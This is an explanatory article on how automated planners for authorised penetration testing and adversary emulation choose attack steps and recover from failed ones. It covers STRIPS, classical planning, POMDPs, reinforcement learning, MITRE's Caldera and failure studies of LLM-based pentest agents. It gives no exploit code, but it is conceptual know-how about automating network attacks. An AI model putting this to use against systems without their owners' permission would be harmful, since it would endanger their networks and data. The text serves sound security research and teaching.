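# How autonomous AI planners choose the steps of a cyberattack and recover when steps fail

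## Goals, actions, preconditions and failure

An autonomous attack planner is a program that takes a goal, such as control of a test network, and chooses each step itself, including what to do when a step fails. Most published planners are designed for penetration testing or adversary emulation, two established practices in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to show the owner where it is weak.

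In a penetration test, assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network, according to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2008). They usually look for combinations of weaknesses, since two small flaws together may give more access than either does alone. Adversary emulation is broader because it copies the behaviour of real attackers over a whole attack, from the first survey of the target to the final theft or sabotage, so it tests the defenders as well as the software. According to *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025), organisations use it to measure their own defences, trainers use it to run exercises on simulated networks (cyber ranges), and researchers and vendors use it to repeat the same attack when they compare security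 products.

This work takes skilled people a lot of time. NIST warns that a penetration test can also damage the systems being tested, and suggests that one a year may be enough given the cost and risk. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, cite an industry estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million security workers. These problems have led to interest in automation. A program could in principle test more often, and could repeat an attack exactly, which human teams find hard. Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, argue for having the program carry out the attack rather than only map possible routes, because a map leaves out details that only appear during execution and gives defenders no live activity on which to test their alarms.

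### Playbooks and goals

The simplest thing to automate is a playbook, a sequence of steps that a person has written in advance. The best-known written playbooks are the *Adversary Emulation Plans* from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE used public threat reports and ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to describe how a team might imitate a hacking group known as APT3. A companion manual covers the group's behaviour command by command. The plans give the human operator some choice in how to carry out each step.

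A program that follows a playbook has no such freedom unless someone builds it in. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) lists three requirements for full automation: generating the playbook, executing it, and recovering from failure. If any of these is missing, a person has to intervene.

The alternative to a scripted playbook is to give the program a goal and have it find the steps. Users of Bounty Hunter, an emulation planner from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, can set a goal such as stealing sensitive files without describing the network or giving the files' names. Playbooks are still useful because they stay close to what a particular group is known to do and make it easy to run the same attack against two products.

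Suppose an employee has permission to fetch a folder from a colleague's locked office. A playbook might tell them to go to reception, ask for the spare key, unlock the door and take the folder. This fails if the receptionist is at lunch. An employee told only to bring the folder can look for another way to get it, but needs to know more from the start, namely what each possible step requires and what it achieves.

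### Describing an action

The standard way to write that knowledge down comes from robotics. In the late 1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute was building Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room, and needed a program to plan its movements. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note named for the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, described the design before the program was finished. The published article, also titled *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), followed at a conference in London.

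The method starts from a state, a description of the world at one moment, for example that the door is locked, the spare key is at reception and the folder is on the desk. A goal is a condition that the planner must make true, here that the employee has the folder. An action (STRIPS used the word "operator") has a name, a set of preconditions that must hold before it can happen, and a set of effects. The effects come in two lists, the facts that the action adds to the description and the facts that it deletes. The preconditions of "unlock the door" are that the employee is at the door and holds the right key. The action adds "the door is unlocked" and deletes "the door is locked".

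Everything on neither list stays as it was. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed special axioms to state every relation that each action left unchanged, such as that unlocking a door does not move the folder or any other object in the building. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) judged their simpler assumption to be arguably the key technical contribution of the work.

A program can search for a plan when actions are written in this form. STRIPS compares the goal with the present state, picks an action whose effects would supply what is missing, and treats that action's unmet preconditions as new goals. To have the folder, the employee must take it, which requires being inside. Getting inside requires unlocking the door, which requires the key, and getting the key requires asking at reception. The employee can ask at reception now, so the plan begins with that step.

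Attack planners keep this scheme, but they store knowledge, meaning the facts gathered so far, instead of the state of the network, because an attacker sees only what earlier actions have revealed. In the formal model that Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues give, an action is possible exactly when all its preconditions are in the knowledge. A successful action adds its effects, which they call postconditions, and nothing is ever removed. Miller and colleagues also use descriptions without deletions, and had seen none in the literature that modelled deletions explicitly. Leaving out deletions simplifies the model, but the knowledge can become outdated. If an administrator changes a password during the exercise, for example, the old one stays in the planner's knowledge.

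Miller and colleagues also sort an attacker's actions by what the attacker gains. Some actions extend the foothold, meaning the machines and accounts the attacker controls. Others extend the attacker's knowledge, and a few do both. In the office example, unlocking the door extends the foothold, while reading the names on the doors to find the colleague's room extends knowledge.

Preconditions determine which actions are possible, but usually several are. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) says a planner must determine which actions are feasible now and which of them, together with the paths that follow, has the highest value. Planners commonly judge value using rewards, which are numbers attached to actions, high for those that matter to the user and low or zero for the rest. Since the valuable action is rarely available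 at once, the planner also needs to assign value to the steps that lead to it. It does this with a discount factor, a number below one that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. If γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards of successive actions, the sequence is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

Suppose taking the folder is worth 100, every other action is worth nothing, and the discount factor is 0.5. Asking at reception leads to the folder two steps later, so its future reward is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25. The employee could instead apply to the facilities department, which means filling in a form, waiting for approval, collecting a key, unlocking the door and taking the folder. The form is four steps from the folder, so filling it in scores 6.25, and the employee goes to reception. The score of 25 is right only if reception has the key. Simple planners count steps and leave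 out the chance that a step will fail. A richer model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), includes probabilities for what the planner cannot see.

### Planning before acting and planning while acting

Offline planning finishes before the first action, while online planning chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) compares the two. The offline methods it surveys compute the best action for every situation that could arise. This often took more than an hour for large problems, and it has to be redone after a small change in how the environment behaves. An online method considers only the present situation and a short stretch of the future. It copes better with change but has less time to compute, because it must plan between actions.

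So an offline plan can include branches. The employee could decide in advance to try the facilities department if the receptionist is out. Whether such a plan is good enough for an attack depends on whether the planner can list the branches in advance, and Miller and colleagues base their case on this point.

Miller and colleagues compare two actions. When an attacker exploits a known flaw, the uncertainty is whether the target has the flaw and whether the attempt worked. Both questions have yes-or-no answers, so a planner can prepare for each. When an attacker extracts stored login credentials from a computer, the result may be nothing, credentials for accounts the attacker didn't know existed, credentials with no present use, or credentials that work immediately. Several of these usually occur together. A planner could list these four categories beforehand, but not the specific accounts,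 and the next step depends on those accounts. They call this unbounded uncertainty.

From this they conclude that attacking an unfamiliar network is more about choosing the best action now than finding a complete plan. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) had made a similar argument about robotics and logistics in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*. There, plans stay partial as long as the modelling and information-gathering needed to prevent a possible mistake would be more of a burden than the mistake itself.

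For some tests, it is fair for the network's owner to give the planner a map. NIST describes insider tests in which the assessors start with what an ordinary employee would know, while outsiders get little beyond a range of network addresses. A complete and accurate map gives a strong advantage to classical planning, which searches for a sequence of actions from a known start to a goal, because the search will find a valid sequence if one exists in the model. Miller and colleagues argue that configuration details take a long time to collect and that defenders can hardly keep track of them all. That seems right for a large organisation, where a sequence that is valid on the map may not work on the real network. For a small laboratory network, the owner can still supply the map.

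### How steps fail

Shakey's designers found early on that the robot often ended up somewhere other than where the plan predicted. They added an execution monitor, a routine that worked out which facts the rest of the plan still depended on and checked them after every step. If a door was already open, the monitor could skip the unlocking step. If a step had failed, it could repeat that step, and if no part of the old plan fitted the situation, it triggered replanning. But Fikes and Nilsson point out that the monitor assumed the robot's sensor readings were correct. It also did not gather more information when a fact was uncertain.

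Those gaps matter more on a network, where a planner gets most of its information from the text output of tools. Failures can be divided into four kinds by what the planner can observe at the time.

| Failure | In the office | What the planner can see |
|---|---|---|
| The action does not run | The employee puts the key in upside down and it will not turn | An error |
| The action runs and finds nothing | The employee searches a drawer for a spare key and the drawer is empty | A normal result without the expected effect |
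| The planner misreads the result | The employee finds the key to room 241 and reads the tag as 214 | Nothing wrong, until a later step fails |
| The action succeeds but leads nowhere | The employee obtains a key that opens only the storeroom | Success, with the goal no closer |

Published counts of failures do not match these rows exactly, but they show rough proportions. Deng and colleagues took 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five penetration-testing systems built on language models, and two researchers sorted them by cause. Missing tools and wrong command syntax, which mostly belong in the first row, accounted for 26%. Misparsed output and gaps in knowledge together made up 16%. Another 16% of the runs failed because the agent committed too early to one route, and 12% because it kept exploring and never moved to an attack. In the last two cases, individual steps could succeed while the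 attack made no progress.

Their list has no category for a search that finds nothing, probably because an empty result rarely makes a run fail on its own. Empty results are ordinary, and the outcome depends on which action the planner chooses next. In one Bounty Hunter experiment, the planner searched the script files on a machine for an administrator's password, found none, and reached its goal by another action.

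The remaining 30% of the failures Deng and colleagues reported came from forgetting earlier findings and from failing to join completed stages into a chain. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) has a related category for agents that hold the relevant findings but never connect them into a next step. These failures occur in the planner between steps, so labels on individual actions will not capture them. Lovelace and colleagues also separate two errors that the third row combines: drawing a conclusion that the tool output does not support, and asserting a fact with no support and then reasoning from it.

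### How a planner can respond

The mildest response is to correct the action and retry it, such as by turning a key the right way up. This suits an action that did not run, provided that something changes between attempts, because searching the same empty drawer again achieves nothing.

A planner can also substitute another action that has the same effect. In the precondition-and-effect scheme this is almost mechanical, since the planner still needs the key and can look up which other actions supply one. NIST advises human testers to do the same, trying another vulnerability found in the survey when an attack on one proves impossible. It can be hard to tell a substitute from a retry, and Lovelace and colleagues apply a strict standard when they judge whether an agent has stalled. They don't count a new username, file path, word list or command option as a different approach, so an agent can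 issue dozens of distinct commands and still be trying the same approach.

A planner can respond to a failed step by gathering more information, which Shakey's monitor could not do. The employee with a doubtful key tag can walk over and read the number on the door. Gathering information is the natural remedy when the planner has misread a result, but the planner must first have some reason to doubt what it knows, and a misreading seldom provides one. It also helps when the planner runs out of substitute actions, because a new search may reveal actions that were not possible before. NIST's model of a penetration test includes a loop from attack back to discovery for this purpose.

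The last response is to try a different route to the goal, or to give up the goal. This choice depends on whether the current route is still worth pursuing. The storeroom key works and no error has appeared, but the employee has to judge whether it is worth the time to look for another key that may be inside. Deng and colleagues found that the agents they studied could not tell whether a path needed 3 more steps or 30, which human testers judge from experience. An agent that cannot judge this can persist on a dead route until its budget runs out, or leave a good one a step too soon.

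## Earlier attack planners, from fixed plans to learned policies

Before language models, researchers tried three main ways to automate attack planning: classical planning, partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses many practice attacks in a simulator to produce a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The three approaches differ most clearly when a step fails.

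### Plans that assume every step works

In *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (2005), Boddy, Gohde and colleagues described an early attack planner they built at Adventium Labs to help administrators judge the threat from malicious insiders. These insiders can combine hacking with walking into a colleague's office or deceiving someone by email.

They modelled a small office with four computers, a firewall and a secret document that an employee called Bob wants to read without permission. The model had 56 kinds of action, each with preconditions and effects in the style of STRIPS, written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that many planning programs can read. Unlike many attack planners, theirs did not assume that an attacker's access can only grow.

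An existing planner called Metric-FF then searched for a plan. It works forward from the starting state and estimates how far each new state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which no action makes a true fact false. Metric-FF first runs a fast search guided by these estimates, but this search can miss a plan that exists. If it finds nothing, Metric-FF runs a slower search that covers every possibility, and if that also finds nothing, no plan exists in the model.

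When the planner found an attack, the researchers changed a line or two of the model to block it and ran the planner again. They blocked one attack by moving a type of network traffic behind the firewall and another by taking away Bob's access to a colleague's office. After seven attacks, the planner found no more plans for Bob. The researchers then made the system administrator his accomplice, and the planner found two more. The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and each took less than five seconds to compute.

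This shows how a classical planner gets around an obstacle, but the planner did not detect the closed routes. Each new search succeeded because the researchers had first corrected the model. Boddy and colleagues acknowledged that their plans did not account for likelihood and treated an attack as either possible or impossible. Experts who reviewed the work also thought the model would need to be about ten times larger to represent a real system.

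Analysts read Bob's plans, but no program carried them out. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, who worked at the penetration-testing software company Core Security, connected a planner to a tool that could carry out its plans. Their paper, *Attack Planning in the Real World* (2013), was first presented at a workshop in 2010. Their program translated the tool's attacks and its record of the target network into PDDL, obtained a plan, and passed it back to the tool to execute. The planner had about 1,800 actions to choose from, because an attack needs a separate description for each operating system it works on.

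This planning method handled much larger networks than earlier ones. Earlier researchers tried to build a graph of every possible attack, and most of their methods could only handle fewer than 20 machines. The planner explores only the part of the graph that looks promising. It found an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. It could also plan an attack of more than 60 steps that passed through 20 machines in succession.

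Lucangeli Obes and colleagues added that the plan reaches the goal only if all its actions succeed, and noted that even well-tested attacks sometimes fail. The planner also needed a full record of the network before it started. *Simulated Penetration Testing*, a survey by Hoffmann (2015), the computer scientist who wrote Metric-FF, explains how Core Security's commercial product obtained this record. The product first scanned the network thoroughly, then gave the planner the most plausible configuration for each machine. It had statistics on how often each attack worked, but used them only to penalize unreliable attacks. This steered the planner towards reliable steps but did not prepare it for a step that failed.

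Suppose the twelfth step of a plan fails even though all its preconditions held in the model. Planning again from the same description would produce the same step, so a person or another program first has to remove the failed action from the description or correct the fact that was wrong. But several facts could be wrong. If the spare key does not open the colleague's office, it may be the wrong key, or someone may have bolted the door from inside. An employee who rules out only that key may fetch another copy, which won't open a bolted door. A classical model cannot represent one explanation as more likely than another, so it can't be used to decide which fact to correct.

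Lucangeli Obes and colleagues left planning with incomplete knowledge to future work and suggested two approaches. One was to plan with probabilities. The other was to put a second program above the planner. This program would assume a missing detail, run the planner on that assumption, and keep or discard the assumption after trying the plan on the network.

Classical planning is still used where a good description of the target is available. *ChainReactor* (De Pasquale, Grishchenko and colleagues, 2024) applies it to privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited rights on a machine gains greater control of it. It searches for chains of steps that together give access no single step would. It rediscovered the known chains on practice machines from hacking competitions, and found previously unknown chains on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud and 4 in Digital Ocean's. Complete knowledge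 is a more reasonable assumption for a single machine than for a whole network, since someone with an account on a machine can inspect much of its configuration.

*Hybrid Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution Exploit Chains* (2025) presents ALFA-Chains, a system that looks for exploit chains across whole networks. A language model classifies known attacks so the system can describe them in PDDL, and standard planners search for the chains. This removes much of the manual work that Boddy and colleagues put into their model. It does not by itself help when a step fails, because a standard planner still treats each description as correct.

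### Planning with probabilities

Carlos Sarraute, who had worked on Core Security's classical planner, developed an alternative with Olivier Buffet and Jörg Hoffmann. In a 2011 workshop paper, *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013), they presented their first version and criticised classical planning for ignoring the incomplete knowledge typical of hacking. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) presented a fuller model in 2012.

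They give the example of an attacker who knows two attacks on different programs on the same machine. Both work only if a certain protection is off. If the first attack fails, the protection is probably on, so the second will probably fail too. A classical planner that only removes the first attack from its list would try the second next. To do better, a planner has to treat the failure as evidence that the protection is on.

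A POMDP makes this possible by separating the true state from what the planner observes. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations, together with four further parts:

- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a turns state s into state s′
- the probability P(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′
- a reward for each action and its result
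- an initial belief, which gives each state a probability before the attack begins

In the model from Sarraute and colleagues, a state records which machines the attacker controls and what software the others run. The actions are scans, attacks and giving up. The reward is the value of a newly captured machine, minus penalties for the time an action takes and the risk of detection.

The planner never sees the state directly, so it works from its belief, which it updates after every action. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the update in two stages. A prediction stage works out where the action may have led, and a correction stage compares each possibility with the observation. Written as one formula, a form of Bayes' rule, the new probability of state s′ is

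b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and the sum runs over all the states the system could have been in. Dividing by the last term, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one. The updated belief contains everything from the attack's history that matters for choosing the next action, so the planner does not have to store the history.

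Suppose a planner starts with a 40% probability that a machine has a certain weakness. An attempt to use the weakness works 80% of the time if it exists, and never works if it does not. The attempt fails. This could have happened in two ways:

- The weakness exists and the attempt failed anyway, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.
- The weakness does not exist, which has a probability of 0.6 and makes failure certain.

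The probability of a failure is 0.68, so the probability that the weakness exists is now 0.08 ÷ 0.68, or about 12%. If a second attempt has the same independent chance of working and also fails, the probability that the weakness exists drops to about 2.6%.

Sarraute and colleagues make the stronger assumption that a machine's configuration fully determines whether an attack on it works. One failure then rules out every configuration in which the attack would have succeeded, so repeating it is pointless. The failure is also evidence about whether other attacks will work. In their example, the second attack has about a 20% chance of success once a scan has found the first program on the machine. That chance falls to about 5% if the first attack fails. With a reward of 100 for capturing the machine and −10 for an attempt, the expected value of the second attack drops from 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10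 to 100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5. The planner gives up on the machine because giving up has a value of 0.

This gives the planner a principled way to decide when to abandon a route, which a classical plan lacks. The planner uses the same calculation to decide when a scan is worth running. Core Security's classical planner needed extensive scanning before it could start, while the POMDP planner scans only when the result could affect its next choice.

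The calculation depends on the initial belief, though. If the starting probability were 90% instead of 40%, the same failed attempt would leave a 64% chance that the weakness exists, and the planner might well persist. Sarraute and colleagues assumed that an earlier test had recorded every machine perfectly, then estimated which programs users had updated since. In their example, the protection starts switched off, but after 30 days the probability that it is on is more than 70%. They called their model of updates reasonable but not realistic. Three years later, Hoffmann still considered the question of how to choose the initial belief wide open.

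### Dividing a large network

The number of possible states is a harder problem. In the two-attack example, each of the two programs can be absent, present and safe, or present and vulnerable, which makes nine combinations. The protection can be on or off, which doubles that to 18. Adding one state for a captured machine and one for an abandoned attack gives 20 states for a single machine. The configurations multiply across machines, so ten machines with 18 configurations each have about 3.6 trillion combinations. A real machine also has far more than two relevant programs.

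*Belief-State Engine* notes that finding the exact best policy is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, meaning no efficient general method is known. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Sarraute and colleagues used an approximate method that computes values only for a representative selection of the beliefs a planner could reach. The method was still too slow for a large network treated as one problem, so they divided the network at four levels.

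The top level looks for subnetworks that are the only way into some further part of the network. The program first calculates the value of attacking that further part, then adds it to the value of reaching the subnetwork that leads there. Where several subnetworks are connected by more than one route, the second level compares the paths to each valuable subnetwork and keeps the best. The third level chooses which machine in a subnetwork to attack first, since the others are easier to reach from inside. Only the fourth level, which plans the attack on a single machine, uses a POMDP.

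Sarraute and colleagues proved that the split at the top does not reduce the value of the best attack and that the approximations below it never overestimate an attack's value. But the division limits how the planner can respond to failure. On a single machine, each failure changes the planner's belief and can change its next action. Across a subnetwork, however, the planner chooses its first target in advance. If it fails to get in, it abandons that path and tries the next one. Sarraute and colleagues acknowledge that the best attacker might switch between machines as results come in, but their method gives up this option to run faster.

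They tested the method in simulation, on a network layout that Core Security used in its own testing. For networks of up to six machines, they could compare it with a single POMDP for the whole network. Dividing the problem reduced attack quality by 2% on average and by 14% in the worst case. They estimated quality from 2,000 simulated attacks, and the random variation was almost as large as the average difference. With about 100 machines and 100 attacks, planning took less than 37 seconds.

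These results show that the method is fast enough for a network of realistic size. They are weaker evidence that the plans are good at that size, because the average loss rose to 4.4% at six machines and no comparison was possible for larger networks. Sarraute and colleagues also left open whether their planner was more cost-effective than the classical one that Core Security already sold. Scale has remained a common objection to this approach, and Wang and colleagues cite it in explaining why they built CheckMate, a more recent system, around classical planning.

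### Policies learned by trial and error

A POMDP planner also needs a probability for every outcome of every action. Schwartz (2019) argued in the thesis *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* that software and attacks change too quickly to keep such a model accurate. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions and gradually learns from the rewards it receives which ones work in which situations.

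Schwartz used a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, γ is the discount factor, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state. The step size α sets how much each update changes Q(s, a).

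In the earlier office example, asking at reception had a future reward of 25, and filling in the form for the facilities department had one of 6.25. Suppose the employee starts with these estimates, α and γ are both 0.5, and reception is always empty. After the first failed visit, the reward is zero and asking again is still the best action, with an estimate of 25. The new estimate is halfway between the old estimate of 25 and 0 + 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, which is 18.75. After five failed visits, the estimate is about 5.9, which is below 6.25, so the employee fills in the form instead.

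This adjustment takes place during training, and Schwartz tested the finished policies with learning turned off. A finished policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so it repeats a failed attempt if the recorded state has not changed. Schwartz therefore had the programs take a small share of random actions during the tests, partly so that they would not stay stuck forever.

Schwartz built a training simulator of networks divided by firewalls. A state records which machines the attacker has captured or can reach, and whether each vulnerable service on each machine is present, absent or unknown. With 16 machines and five services, the service records alone allow 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸. Schwartz compared three versions of Q-learning. Two store every estimate in a table. One of these explores by trying random actions, and the other by favouring actions it has seldom tried.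 The third version uses a neural network to calculate the estimates, so experience in one state can affect its choices in similar states.

Each version trained for two minutes on a laptop. On three networks of 16 machines, the neural network reached both of the sensitive machines in all 30 test runs. The tables did so in 90% to 100% of runs. A program that chose every action at random succeeded in 40%, 53% and 97% of runs on the three networks, so success rate alone is a weak measure here. But the random program took many more actions than the three learned policies, which all came close to the shortest possible attack in their best runs.

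On the network where random actions did well, the table with random exploration did slightly worse than chance, at 90%. Schwartz suggests that a random action during the test probably took it into a state it had rarely met in training, where it got stuck. These random actions were meant to free a policy from dead ends, but they could also lead it into new ones. The neural network was more consistent, probably because it could use what it had learned in similar states.

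Schwartz then varied the number of machines, with five vulnerable services, and the number of available attacks, with 18 machines.

| Version | From 3 to 43 machines | From 1 to 51 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Table, random exploration | Good up to 33 machines, worse than random actions at 43 | Close to the best possible throughout |
| Table, seldom-tried actions first | Fell quickly above 18 machines, worse than random actions at 43 | Below the best possible, but steady |
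| Neural network | Fell quickly above 18 machines, still better than random actions at 43 | Little better than random actions |

The short training time explains part of this. In two minutes, the neural network method could complete about 4,000 practice attacks on a 16-machine network, while the table-based methods completed more than 170,000. Schwartz expected longer training to help with larger networks, at least up to a point, so the results don't show a fixed limit on the method.

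Later results depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) extended Schwartz's simulator with three attack scenarios that required different kinds of action. The A3C algorithm solved all three stages of the test. Q-learning with a neural network failed in every stage, and ordinary Q-learning solved only the first stage, and only in one scenario.

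### From the simulator to a real network

Schwartz chose a simple simulator because reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and networks of virtual machines, though much more realistic, are slow and take a lot of computing power to run. Schwartz concludes in the thesis that policies would need training in a more realistic simulator before practical use, and suggests tests on virtual machines as a next step.

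Some of the simplifications affect how a policy learns to handle failure. In the simulator, each attack on a vulnerable service has a fixed probability of success, so a policy can do well by repeating a failed attack until it works. On a real machine, an attack may fail because of a setting the simulator leaves out, and every repetition will then fail for the same reason. The policy has had no practice at recognising this.

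Schwartz's programs also knew the layout of the network from the start. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), an evaluation of reinforcement learning for penetration testing, assumes less prior knowledge. Testers discover the layout piece by piece and do not know how a machine is set up until they scan it, and whether an attack works depends on factors they cannot predict. Training under these conditions brings what the program knows closer to what a real tester knows, but a simulator can still respond to an attack differently from a real machine.

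### What each model leaves out

Hoffmann's survey sorts attack-planning models by how they handle uncertainty and by how freely their actions can affect one another. On uncertainty, it places the Markov decision process (MDP), which has uncertain outcomes but no hidden state, between classical planning and the POMDP. Schwartz's simulator is an MDP whose state is the attacker's own knowledge.

| Model | Where the uncertainty lies | What the model leaves out |
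|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Nowhere | Doubt about the network's layout and the configuration of its machines |
| MDP, in Hoffmann's version | In the outcome of each action | What one result implies about other actions |
| POMDP, in Hoffmann's basic version | In the hidden configuration of each machine | Doubt about the network's layout |

The MDP is much easier to solve than the POMDP, and a company like Core Security already has most of the probabilities it needs, as statistics on how often each attack works. But these probabilities stay the same throughout the attack. If two attacks depend on the same protection, the failure of one does not lower the estimate for the other. An attack with a 30% chance of success keeps that chance however often it fails, so in the model, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to get in eventually, even if the machine does not have the weakness.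 Hoffmann compares this to throwing dice until the right number comes up. The survey's remedy is to allow each attack only once on each target.

Hoffmann's basic models also share the assumptions that an attacker never loses access it has gained and that attacks do not change the network's configuration. Hoffmann considers these assumptions acceptable for most attacks. In the two models with uncertainty, a failed attack changes nothing, although some real attacks crash the target when they fail. The POMDP that Sarraute and colleagues tested does allow for crashes.

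These models also leave out the defender. Hoffmann did so to keep the problem manageable, and argued that an attack is largely over once someone notices it. But a failed attempt can alert the defender, and his model omits this important consequence of failure. Sarraute and colleagues include a fixed penalty for the risk of detection, but their model has no defender who responds to an attack.

Hoffmann assumed that security staff would use these planners to study a model of their network, without carrying out the attacks. In such a model, every action runs and the planner always receives the correct result. A planner that acts on a working network must also handle commands that fail to run and output that it misreads.

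## Caldera and planning during the exercise

A planner that acts on a working network has to read the result of each action before it chooses the next. MITRE built its adversary emulation platform, Caldera, to do this. *Network attack simulation systems and methods* (Strom, Korban and colleagues, 2019), a patent first filed in June 2015, describes the basic arrangement. The user installs client programs on the computers in the exercise. A central server chooses an action and sends it to a client, which carries it out and returns the resulting data. The server uses that data to choose the next action.

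The exercise begins with the attacker already in control of one computer. Strom and colleagues explain that existing tools examined only the exposed outside of a network, while defenders increasingly assumed that attackers were already inside. In their conference slides, *CALDERA*, Applebaum and Miller (2017) add that defenders cannot know which attacks they have missed unless they launch some themselves.

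### From a fixed diagram to a planner

The first version of Caldera followed a finite-state machine, a diagram of attack stages with arrows showing which stage may follow which, and did no planning. This worked in MITRE's own tests, but Applebaum and Miller found it hard to extend because each new technique meant reworking the diagram. The attacks were also predictable, so defenders could easily spot them.

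Applebaum, Miller and colleagues described a replacement in *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (2016), presented at ACSAC, a computer security conference. They borrowed from classical planning, describing the network in logic and giving each action preconditions and effects. The program can then work out which actions are possible and how to combine them, and a developer can add a technique by describing only that technique.

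Their method of comparing plans resembles the one used in Markov decision processes, which attach rewards to actions. The user gives each kind of action a reward R. If a plan consists of the actions a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, its score is

S = R(a₁) ÷ 1 + R(a₂) ÷ 2 + … + R(aₙ) ÷ n

In the office example, taking the folder was worth 100 and everything else was worth nothing. The plan of going to reception takes the folder at the third step, so it scores 100 ÷ 3, or about 33. The plan that starts with the facilities department's form takes five steps and scores 20. With a discount factor of 0.5, these plans scored 25 and 6.25. Dividing by the step number penalizes long plans less. A reward at the tenth step keeps a tenth of its value, while a discount factor of 0.5 would reduce it to less than 1/500 of its value.

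The score also counts rewards collected along the way, so the shortest plan does not always score highest. Suppose the employee could climb through an open office window and take the folder in two steps. That plan scores 50, and the reception plan scores 33. But if the user also gives a reward of 40 for obtaining a key, the reception plan's score rises to 40 + 33 = 73. This is useful in an exercise, where the user may want to test whether the defenders notice a particular kind of theft rather than run the quickest attack.

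The reward for an action depends on the kind of action, regardless of the target, so extracting stored passwords earns the same reward on any computer. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that defenders would benefit greatly from a planner that could target a specific computer. They thought their planner could be adapted to do this, but that it would take a lot of manual work on the goals and rewards and might not find the best attack.

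### Facts the attacker lacks

In their 2018 paper, Miller and colleagues explain why a program in this position can't just find a complete plan and follow it. They define the full problem by the set P of all facts that could be true or false on the network, the available actions A, the starting facts I and the goal G. A planner that had all of P could search for a sequence of actions leading from I to G.

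At step i, an attacker is aware of only part of P, called Fᵢ. It can be aware of a possible fact without knowing whether it is true. For example, it can consider whether an account called Joe is an administrator only after it has found the account. The POMDP planners in the previous section had a full list of possibilities but were unsure which was true, whereas this attacker's list is incomplete.

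Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small simulated network. With a complete map, the route to the target is clear. The first computer holds an employee's login details, which open a second computer and then a third. The third holds a colleague's login details, which open the target. At the start, however, the attacker has discovered only the first computer, not the employees or the target, so it cannot plan this route.

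To experiment with such cases, they built a simulation in which two programs took turns. One held the complete network, and the other played the attacker. When the attacker submitted an action, the first program checked that it was allowed, made any changes to the network, and returned only what a real attacker would have learned.

Every planner that Miller and colleagues describe works in the same loop:

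1. Update the record of what is known.
2. Find the actions whose preconditions the record satisfies.
3. Build plans that begin with those actions.
4. Score the plans.
5. Carry out the first action of the best plan.
6. Read the result, and return to step 1 unless the goal has been reached.

The planner discards the rest of the plan each time and plans again from its latest information, so it needs no separate routine for repairing a plan that has gone wrong. It can still repeat a failed action if the record stays the same, because the same calculation can produce the same choice. In one of their early action descriptions, Miller and colleagues dealt with repetition by adding a precondition that let the attacker survey a computer only if it had not already done so.

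### Planning past an unknown result

Building plans is the hardest part of the loop because a plan of several steps has to continue past actions whose results the planner cannot know in advance, such as a search for passwords. Miller and colleagues tried three ways of planning past such actions.

Initially, the planner generated a complete hypothetical network consistent with the information it had so far. For each kind of action, it found the quickest plans for making that action possible and carrying it out. It scored these plans and recorded a vote for the first action of the best one. It repeated this process many times, as in a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random trials to estimate something too complicated to calculate directly. It then carried out the action with the most votes.

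In simulation, this approach did better than a finite-state machine. It also beat a greedy strategy that did not build plans, which suggests that looking ahead helped. However, the test favoured planning. The simulated network contained only computers and accounts, and the attacking program had the same descriptions of the actions as the program that ran the network, so the actions it took always behaved as described.

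Miller and colleagues judged the approach impractical outside the simulation. Inventing an entire network before every action took a long time, and each guess added a chance of error. They then had the planner start from the known facts and add only a few guesses according to fixed rules. For example, if the planner knew of a computer but not who administered it, it would guess an administrator from the accounts it knew or invent a new one. This version performed significantly better in the simulation.

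It was still too slow for Caldera itself, which tracked 15 kinds of object, including files, user accounts and running programs. Many of these had several fields to fill in. Miller and colleagues could not see how the planner should decide how many running programs to invent on an unfamiliar computer, or what each should look like.

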